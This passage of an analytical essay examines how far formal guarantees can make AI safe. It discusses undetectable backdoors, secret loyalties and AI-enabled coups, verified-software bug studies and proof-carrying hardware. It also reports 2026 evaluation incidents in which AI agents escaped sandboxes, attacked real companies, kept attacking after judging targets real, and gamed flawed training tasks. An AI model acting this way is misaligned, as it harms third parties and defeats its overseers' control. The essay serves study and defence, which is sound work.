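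His moral is a little too bleak, though. David Wheeler showed in a 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, that a second compiler from an independent source can expose a corrupted one. Roughly, the investigator uses the second compiler to rebuild the suspect one from its published source code, then compares the result with the compiler the supplier delivered. The test works unless both compilers have been corrupted in the same way. So a buyer has to believe that the two suppliers aren't colluding, but doesn't have to trust either one completely.

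### Backdoors that a buyer cannot detect

A trained AI model is harder to check than a compiler because it consists of numbers rather than readable source code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has planted a backdoor, so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, turns a rejection into an approval. The firm can then sell these changes to applicants.

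Goldwasser and colleagues proved two theorems about what the bank could find out. Both are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and assume the bank has realistic computing power.

The first applies to any classifier, but only when the bank can only submit inputs and look at the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security assumes, the bank can't feasibly find any input on which the corrupted model and the original differ. Even someone who has seen altered applications succeed can't work out how to alter a new one.

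In the second theorem, the bank can examine everything, including the model's full description and training data, and still can't tell a corrupted model from an honestly trained one. But the theorem covers only two fairly simple kinds of model, those that use "random Fourier features" and neural networks with a single hidden layer. It also rests on stronger assumptions. For the first kind, certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, must be too hard to solve. For the second, it must be too hard to find a tightly linked group hidden in a large random network. Many cryptographers believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

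Suppose an efficient verifier reads a model's weights and never approves a model whose answers can be flipped by a tiny change to the input. It must reject every model with this kind of backdoor. The second theorem implies that it must also reject practically all honest models of the same type. If it approved a noticeable share of them, its verdict would help the bank tell honest models from corrupted ones, which the theorem rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues describe undetectable backdoors as a significant roadblock to certifying that a model resists such changes.

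Goldwasser and colleagues show that at least one of their backdoors survives further training by the buyer, so retraining may not remove a backdoor the buyer hasn't found. Adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the secret input changes that trigger it are, and a seller who expects the noise can plan for it. The researchers advise assuming that a backdoor may be present whenever the trainer of a classifier is untrusted.

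Supporters of formal guarantees can fairly reply that the verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework can check outputs without inspecting the model. If the DNA tool's backdoor produced a harmful sequence, an uncompromised verifier with an adequate specification would reject the sequence, whatever had prompted it. Checking outputs protects the bank less, because a corrupt approval looks like any other and there is no independent definition of a correct loan decision. The method requires that harm be recognisable in the output and that somebody other than the malicious designer control the verifier.

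The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker has to teach the model a rule for when to misbehave. Kaneko proves that if ordinary training can teach the model this rule, then a defender with full access and as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

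The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and finding them may be the hardest part. A malicious designer can also control more than the labels. He can choose every aspect of training or alter the finished model directly, as the constructions in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper require. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful to an honest company worried about a data supplier than to a customer worried about the company.

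### Designers who want no guarantee

Designers would use any of these deceptions only if they wanted other people to believe in a guarantee, and some won't care. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the "Dr Evil" problem, after the villain of the Austin Powers films.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction. If a person reaches for its off switch, it can infer that it was probably about to do something the person didn't want, and that letting the person switch it off is the better choice. Russell argues that, under suitable assumptions, designers could prove that such a machine benefits people. But a malicious designer doesn't want to benefit people, so he won't build one. Russell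 regards misuse as an unsolved problem.

A criminal may also want an AI system that no certificate links to him. Yampolskiy suggests that people could create malicious software to commit crimes while avoiding legal responsibility. A rule requiring a guarantee for every powerful system would stop such people only if someone could enforce it, for example with hardware that runs only proven programs.

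Some safety research is useful even to Dr Evil. He wants a machine that reliably obeys him, because one that ignored his orders or pursued its own aims would be dangerous to him too.

### The bad principal problem

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "bad principal problem". The principal is the person or organisation whose intentions an AI system follows. If the principal wants to do harm, a more obedient system is more useful for that purpose. It is also less risky for the principal, who might otherwise hesitate to use something that could go catastrophically wrong. The paper's example is a totalitarian government that uses AI to conduct mass surveillance and entrench its power.

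The effect reverses when a customer wants to do harm. If a developer doesn't want its chatbot to help with weapons, a chatbot that obeys the developer more reliably is more likely to refuse a customer who asks. Greater obedience can therefore protect the public from users while exposing it to developers. Guest and colleagues still expect work on obedience to be highly beneficial overall if others take steps against its side effects. But whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends heavily on how common bad principals are, which they don't estimate.

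Most of the remedies Guest and colleagues propose would keep powerful systems away from malicious people. Governments could license developers and control access to very large computing clusters, and companies could protect their models from theft. At the time, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, so they thought it more important to stop malicious people from getting models that others had built than from training their own. They acknowledged that restricting access to computing clusters could concentrate power.

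In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry about that concentration. They argue that in the past, someone who wanted to seize a country needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but advanced AI could replace those people. One danger they describe is an AI system with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve its customers or the state but was built to serve its designer when it matters. For example, military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup. If AI systems also did most of the work of designing their successors, a secret loyalty could pass from one generation to the next, and few people would be in a position to notice.

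This is like the DNA tool's backdoor, but on the scale of a country. It combines the bad principal problem with the false proof, because the system is perfectly obedient but its published specification misstates whom it obeys. The scenario depends on AI far more capable and more widely trusted than a loan classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger theorem doesn't prove that anyone could hide a complex loyalty in a large language model. But designers have already deceived inspectors with simpler products. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

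Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, making rules against using AI in coups, and giving several parties access to the most capable systems. The last recommendation conflicts with the advice to keep powerful AI in few hands. If there were three developers instead of three hundred, fewer could be malicious, but each malicious one would be much more dangerous.

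### Published specifications and independent checks

According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), a safety measure that cannot resist malevolent people is not a functional safety mechanism. This standard is too strict, since a measure that stops only some dishonest designers, or only accidents, can still be valuable. It is more useful to ask which designers each measure would stop.

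The simplest measure is to publish the specification, so that outsiders can object to harmful rules. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Publication would expose a designer who openly proved compliance with a harmful specification, such as the one for the robot with a minus sign in its code. It does nothing about a designer who publishes an admirable specification and builds something else. Volkswagen, for example, sold cars that exceeded the published emissions limits they were supposed to meet.

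Catching that kind of lie requires an independent check. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test. An AI backdoor triggered by a secret signal is harder to catch, since ordinary use may never reveal it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a test closer to a search for secret loyalties. They trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the aim was. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only submit questions much as a customer would, did not.

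One experiment with four teams can't show how often such investigations would succeed. The concealed aim also lacked the cryptographic protection that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Still, the result suggests that auditors need far more access than customers have. A malicious company would be the least willing to grant that access, unless a regulator or a large buyer insisted.

### Binding a proof to a system

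Cryptography offers an answer to the objection that a proof may describe some other machine. A standard method can reduce a model's weights to a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if the weights did. If the guarantee includes the fingerprint, a customer who has the model can check that the model matches it.

Software companies have long used fingerprints and digital signatures to show that nobody has altered their programs. Verifying a remote chatbot is harder, because the customer has to know which model produced an answer on someone else's computer. Special hardware can certify what it is running, if the customer trusts its manufacturer. Alternatively, the company can attach a mathematical proof that a particular set of weights produced the answer, without revealing the weights. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) generated such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters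 in under 15 minutes, which is impressive but far too slow for a conversation.

A matching fingerprint shows that the customer has the model the seller described, but it doesn't show that the seller trained it honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the seller also prove that it carried out an agreed training procedure correctly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, which the seller must not be able to choose freely. The customer could supply them, or several organisations could generate them together, as long as at least one was honest.

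In principle, this would defeat their backdoors without anyone having to detect them. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also suits only a buyer who knows exactly how to train the model and just needs to rent computing power. Most customers also pay an AI company for its expertise, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case to future research.

No form of binding between a proof and a robot would help if the specification is harmful. If the proof describes an aggressive robot, a customer could confirm beyond reasonable doubt that their robot is the one described, and it would still be aggressive.

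### Models that refuse their makers

Another response to the bad principal problem is to make AI systems less obedient in selected cases. Anthropic has tried this with its Claude models. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 and uses in training, the company asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The reasoning is similar to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's. If would-be dictators no longer need people's cooperation, AI systems should be able to refuse to cooperate.

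A model's refusal could be a real obstacle to one dishonest executive who has to use the same model as everybody else. It is a much weaker obstacle to whoever controls training, who can rewrite the model's instructions or train another model without them. Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including retraining. This makes sense while nobody can be sure that a model's values are sound, but it means the refusal lasts only as long as the model's maker wants it.

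The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says it has specialised models that don't fully fit it. Outsiders face the same problem as the bank. They can read the constitution and watch Claude refuse improper orders, but neither would reveal an exception someone had hidden in training. Instructions to refuse therefore work best alongside outside scrutiny of how the company trains its models.

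### Outside evaluators in AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a form of such scrutiny in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

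The pledges promise some of the continuing inspection that critics of formal guarantees had expected AI companies to refuse. Evaluators inside a company could, in principle, watch a model in training instead of receiving a finished one, and compare the model they are testing with the one on sale. Guest and colleagues note that outsiders also have less incentive than a developer to find that a system is ready for release.

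By early October 2026 the pledges were too recent to have a track record, and much of their value depends on their terms. Evaluators who see only what managers choose to show them could miss a secret loyalty, just as the team without access to the weights missed the concealed aim. The evaluators' independence would depend on who pays them, whether they can publish without permission, and whether anyone has to act on their warnings. The pledges are also voluntary. A designer who is already malicious will not make one, and a company that turned malicious later could withdraw its pledge, although employees, customers and regulators would then have a reason to ask why.

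## What is a guarantee worth if the designer is careless?

Even if a careless designer is honest and the proof is valid, the system can do harm if the specification leaves something out, an assumption about the surroundings is false, or the unverified code around the proven part fails. In the earlier bound on P(H), an omission adds to P(U), while a false assumption or faulty surrounding code adds to P(not A).

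Hardly any AI systems come with a proof, so there is little direct evidence of how often proven AI systems turn out to have faults. Conventional software has a longer record of such proofs, and researchers have looked for faults in programs whose authors had proved them correct.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so that if one crashes, the others carry on. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying consistent when messages arrive late or machines fail. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. All three systems had proofs that a computer could check.

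The researchers read the code and the specifications, then subjected the programs to the kinds of trouble that real networks and disks cause, such as duplicate messages and half-finished writes. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 in all:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Chapar's developers assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them |
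| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | One tool reported success for any program at all if the proof-finding software crashed |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang, although the software was meant to keep a service running. One crash happened in code that a tool had generated from the verified part. A server ran out of a certain kind of memory while helping another that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the server's answers but not how much memory it needed to produce them.

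IronFleet did filter out repeated requests, although its specification didn't require this. To show why the omission mattered, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to turn the filter off, and the altered program still passed verification. In a payment system, a fault like that could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include this property. They added a comment to the code saying so. Their theorem was true, but a customer who assumed that "verified" covered repeated requests would have been wrong. The careless designer of the DNA tool, who forbade only the sequences on a list, left the same kind of gap.

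The study also contains some of the best evidence in favour of proof. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the work and searched for protocol bugs, but found none. In a year of bug reports from four mature, unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. But IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three prototypes, had no bugs in its connecting code.

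Fonseca and colleagues explain the result by redundancy. A verified component can violate a proven property only if a programmer makes a mistake and a gap in the specification or verifier causes verification to miss it. Suppose the chance of a mistake in the code is one in ten, and the chance that verification would miss it is one in a hundred. If the two are independent, the chance of an undetected mistake is one in a thousand.

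Carelessness undermines that independence. A designer who has never thought about duplicate requests will probably leave them out of both the code and the specification. Fonseca and colleagues therefore recommend that people who did not write a specification should write the tests for it. They also built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these tests automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

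In a post to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected to the comparison with unverified systems. He thought the proper comparison was with systems developed using other checking techniques, and asked which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. The objection is fair, because the study shows that proof can keep bugs out of a difficult component but doesn't show that spending the same resources on testing would have done worse.

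### The compiler with a proof

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) came closer to a like-for-like comparison in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* by running the same tests on verified and unverified software. They wrote a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. They translated each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

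Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid programs, including CompCert, most of which had a machine-checked proof of correctness. In one case, a program compiled by CompCert compared −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1, and treated −1 as the larger. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which reads the programmer's code. Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical model of a processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in certain instructions. The developers had assumed that another tool would catch any number that was too big, and in this case it did.

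CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to these reports. By early 2011, the version in development was the only compiler in the study in which the researchers could find no mistranslations, despite about six years of processor time spent looking. They found bugs in every other compiler's "middle end", the part that rearranges a program to make it faster, but never found any in CompCert's verified middle end.

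In both studies, the proven parts held up very well and most of the faults were at the edges. Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, describes a similar pattern in software that implements Raft, the protocol Verdi uses. It warns that formal specifications are rarely complete and that real code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions. But it estimates that without a formal specification, such software would have many orders of magnitude more bugs. Because the company has a commercial interest in the warning, its praise for specifications is more persuasive.

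This is encouraging for verified software but less so for AI. The specifications, connecting code and tools where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs typically came to a few hundred lines, which a careful team can test thoroughly or verify too. An AI agent's connections to the outside world include the websites it can reach, the tools it can operate and the people who act on its output. CompCert's developer could also fix the front end because everyone agreed on what −1 means.

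### What Anthropic assumed about its tests

Leading AI developers had given powerful models hacking exercises in computing environments they believed were closed off from the internet. In 2026, they discovered that this assumption was wrong. The incidents show that capable, well-meaning developers can miss errors in the kind of assumption on which a formal guarantee would depend, although no such guarantee failed here because the companies had no proofs about these models.

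The exercises in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into another machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic commissioned the tests, and an outside company, Irregular, supplied the environment. The Claude models had been through safety training but ran without Anthropic's usual filters and monitoring against misuse, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

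The prompt described each model's environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company noticed. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

Real organisations suffered the consequences:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also deleted records.
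- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered.
- An unnamed research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It searched 141,006 test runs and found these three incidents, but missed a fourth from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. A later search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

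Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the earliest incident made public by then had gone unnoticed for about three months. He wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident strengthens his point because it went unnoticed until August.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, moved its own high-risk tests into stronger isolation, and built a monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they take effect and alerts a person. Outside testers now have to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed and the task has a solution.

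Designers also have to phrase limits as instructions. Anthropic's example is to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In the terms of a formal guarantee, the old wording made a claim about the world where it should have given a specification. When that claim turned out to be false, the prompt contained no rule against going online.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

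OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company reduced its usual safeguards when it ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the trouble came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, though agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

OpenAI relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other. The agents could still use an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service could reach the internet. OpenAI expected them to use it only for packages, but they used it to exchange messages and get online. They then searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, for solutions to their test.

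OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live data service. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or products.

The agents reached the internet through flaws in the package service that nobody had known about. Failing to foresee an unknown flaw is not obviously careless. But OpenAI had several chances to learn that its assumption was false:

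- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out the package service. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not understand how important the message board was.

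The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

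In May and June, OpenAI observed that agents it had believed were isolated were in contact with each other and the internet. This is the kind of observation that would trigger Dalrymple and colleagues' run-time monitor, but OpenAI had no rule that such an observation must stop the test.

Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the prototype and delayed its largest training runs. It restricted internet access, built more isolated sandboxes and put more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. It also set stricter requirements for models' behaviour during development and centralised its handling of incidents.

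### Careless people or badly behaved models?

Anthropic at first put most of the blame on how the task was set up. Its July report describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). The models were given a hacking task and falsely told that everything within reach was simulated, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. A person with the same instructions might have made the same mistake, at least for a while.

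By the end of August the company blamed both its security and the models. Its later assessment also says that Anthropic should not have relied on Claude's statements about its beliefs to make such strong claims about what it believed. The investigators identified two faults they call biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and kept working on the task even when this could do harm.

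Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it could see. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that looked at individual pieces of evidence from the incident were also much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. That counts heavily against the view that the model was simply misinformed.

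The other models behaved somewhat better. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model at first stopped on its own, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

A separate case weakens the defence that the models had been misled. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

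Opinions about the OpenAI incident are similarly divided. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do, with some caution. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. In its written reasoning, one agent described the attack as arguably unauthorised, yet the agents continued it.

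But OpenAI's findings also make the people involved look careless in a way that has little to do with sandboxes. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and some of those may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Many agents also kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding a correct answer, because they wrongly believed the scoring program would require more. OpenAI had given persistent systems tasks that might be impossible, with no acceptable way to give up. This was a gap in the specification, even though nobody had written a formal one.

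Training may connect the two explanations. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training then rewarded them. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. When it froze changes to those tasks for about a month, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including some that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from Anthropic's automatic checks.

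Anthropic tested the connection by deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. It behaved worse than any of the company's public models. If careless training can produce a reckless model, blaming the model doesn't excuse its developer. The link to the actual incidents is still a hypothesis, because Anthropic found no definite cause of the biased reasoning in its own models.

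Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies under criticism. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period includes the agents' worst behaviour but not the staff decisions in May and June, which matter most to the charge of carelessness. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader because it covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

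On the evidence so far, Anthropic's failure to check the connection was negligent by the ordinary standard, since a competent colleague could have found the connection with a simple test beforehand. OpenAI's original reliance on its package service is easier to excuse than its decision to continue after the warnings. Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a model at fault, because better information changed its behavior so little. But Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. If that is right, proper isolation would have prevented even a badly behaved model from doing harm outside the test.

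A verified sandbox might have provided that protection if the proof had covered the right things. Anthropic's environment was open by mistake, so a proof that the sandbox software blocks connections when configured correctly would not have helped. The proof would have had to cover the settings actually in use. At OpenAI, it would have had to cover the package service, which was outside the sandbox and which the agents used to get out.

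Some of the new safeguards need the same scrutiny. Anthropic tested its improved monitors on records of the incidents and found that one, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

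## Can formal guarantees be made to stop misuse as well?

A developer's proof does not stop a customer from misusing a system in ways the specification does not cover, and a developer who wants to do harm can skip the proof. One proposal tries to solve both problems by building machines that run a program or carry out an action only with a proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim that AI programs that carry proofs, on hardware that runs nothing else, "can also eliminate misuse".

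The proposal covers two ways a malicious user might get hold of an AI system. If a company offers a system with proven limits over the internet, no user can make it exceed them. If the user downloads an open model instead, he still needs chips to run it, and the chips would reject any program that broke their rules. A malicious designer could still write such a program, but the chips would prevent him from running it on any powerful machine.

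The argument about online systems is true by definition, and its usefulness depends entirely on what the system provably cannot do. Harm that the specification leaves out still counts towards U in the earlier inequality. The argument about chips is more interesting because it relies only on the goodwill of the people who control the hardware.

### Code that carries its own proof

The computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the 1990s so that people could run a stranger's program without having to trust its author. The recipient sets a rule, such as a ban on reading other programs' memory. The author supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. If someone alters the program in transit, the computer rejects it unless the proof still shows that it obeys the rule.

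Early applications dealt with modest properties, such as whether a program could mistake one type of data for another. Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply the method to much more demanding rules, with AI finding proofs that are too complex for people. Their scheme has four parts:

- Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification.
- Provably compliant hardware is a chip, drone, laboratory machine or other device that cannot act against its rules.
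- Provable contracts are the rules themselves. Before each action, secure hardware checks that the conditions hold, which might include a valid proof or an authorised person's digital signature.
- Meta-contracts are rules for changing the rules. One might set out a voting procedure, or require every contract to obey local law.

Suppose the makers of the DNA tool want to release a new version. An AI system writes the program and a proof that it never proposes a forbidden sequence. Chips in the data centre check the proof against their contract and then run the program. The DNA synthesiser separately checks each sequence against its own contract. If scientists discover a new hazard, the meta-contract determines who must approve a stricter rule. The machines physically cannot break these rules, so compliance does not depend on fear of the courts.

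Tegmark and Omohundro expect the proven programs to be ordinary code, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. AI would first learn a skill as a neural network, and other tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as code. The leading commercial models of 2026 are still neural networks, so chips that applied this standard strictly would reject all of them. A looser standard would let an unproven network suggest actions if each came with a proof, much as in guaranteed safe AI.

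They also argue that there is no other reliable path. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This holds for a computer as a mathematical object, but a real synthesiser also has pumps, chemicals and an owner who can tamper with it, so the violation may involve something outside the mathematical model.

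### Six checks on a bioterrorist

Their main example is a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. A terrorist group uses advanced AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it, releases it from drones, and has AI accounts spread its message on social media afterwards. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a check at every stage:

| Where the check takes place | What it would require |
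|---|---|
| AI that designs molecules | A proof that the design is safe for humans |
| Data-centre chips | A certificate that the AI program is safe |
| Chip factories | Provable safety checks on every chip they sell |
| DNA synthesisers | A proof of safety before the machine operates |
| Drone controllers | A proof that the flight is safe |
| Social media | A proof that each account belongs to a human |

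In this scenario, most of the protection from the six checks comes from the one on the synthesiser. The checks on the design program, the data centre and the chip factory all stop the group from getting a design out of an AI system, so they help only if the group needs AI for that. A group without drones could look for another way to release the virus, and blocking the social media accounts would not save anyone from it.

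The checks could also fail together. Suppose an attack has to pass three checks, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack has a 0.1% chance of getting through. But if all three use the same proof-checking software, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that defeats them all, that rises to about 1.1%. A single global standard makes a shared flaw more likely, although it also gives experts one thing to examine thoroughly.

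### What would a DNA synthesiser have to prove?

Critics took the demand for a proof of safety literally and replied that a proof would require simulating whole human bodies. Even those simulations would not cover every case, because people differ in age, genes and immunity, and a sequence harmless to people might still destroy crops.

Supporters of formal guarantees answered with their narrower test of whether a virus could enter a human cell. This test could catch a new virus that is not on any list, but it would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

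The supporters have sketched a way to allow the therapies. Software would tag every DNA fragment that could help a virus enter cells, and researchers would look for an antibody to neutralise each tagged threat. Synthesisers would refuse only the fragments for which researchers could find no antibody. Clinics could make the antibodies on the spot, and a network would monitor the outside world for the tagged threats.

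Under this scheme, the proof would no longer show that the synthesiser can't make a dangerous virus, because the machine could accept a dangerous fragment if an antibody exists. Safety would then depend on whether doctors get the antibody to patients in time.

Other defenders say the critics attacked a more ambitious claim than the scheme needs. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That requires a list of those pathogens' sequences and a definition of what counts as a match. Engineers could verify the machine's software with existing methods, because checking a sequence against a list only involves comparing symbols and doesn't require a model of the body.

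| What the synthesiser must establish | What it would stop | What it could miss | Useful work it would block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence harms no human body | Known and new threats to people | Harm to crops, animals or unusual patients | Potentially any sequence whose effects are uncertain |
| No resulting virus can enter a human cell | Known and new human viruses | Toxins, and DNA that someone inserts into cells directly | Many gene therapies |
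| An antibody exists for anything that can enter a cell | Viruses that medicine could not counter | Outbreaks that spread faster than treatment | Therapies with no matching antibody |
| The sequence matches nothing on a list | Listed pathogens | Anything new or unlisted | Research on listed pathogens, unless the contract exempts it |

The list is the only version that engineers could build soon. The careless designer of the DNA tool in the first section also used a list, and many DNA suppliers already screen orders against lists without a formal proof that the screening works. A proof would help assure them that the comparison works as specified, and tamper-proof hardware would stop the machine's owner from switching the screening off. Both improvements are worthwhile, but together they would not eliminate misuse.

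Supporters have since said they never meant proofs to be used first for deciding which sequences are safe. They would start with more routine questions, such as whether a computer carried out a calculation correctly or where a component came from, which is sensible. But the stronger claim that critics dispute does appear in the 2023 paper, which calls for proofs of safety from both the design program and the synthesiser.

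### The flexHEG design

Hardware-enabled governance means using features of computer chips to monitor or enforce rules about AI. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues including Dalrymple and Ammann (2025) describe one of the most detailed plans, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA.

Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything that goes in or out. This processor could certify, for example, that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the company's secrets. It could also enforce rules. If sensors detected tampering, the device would wipe its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

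Dalrymple's original idea was close to Tegmark and Omohundro's. Sealed devices would automatically enforce an internationally agreed set of rules, and no authority would need to know who owned the devices or where they were. While writing their report, Petrie and colleagues came to believe that key parts of this idea are probably infeasible, at least in early versions.

One of their reasons is that "malicious intent is not a technical property observable on-chip". When a chip searches a program for security flaws, nothing in the computation shows whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. Hardware can distinguish good uses from bad ones only when the computations differ. Narayanan and Kapoor made much the same point about models, and moving the check to the chip does not avoid the problem.

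FlexHEG could still prevent some misuse. A developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved devices with its safeguards switched on. Customers could then use the model privately but could not copy it or remove the filters. The filters would be no better at recognising harmful requests.

### Old chips, broken seals and rival states

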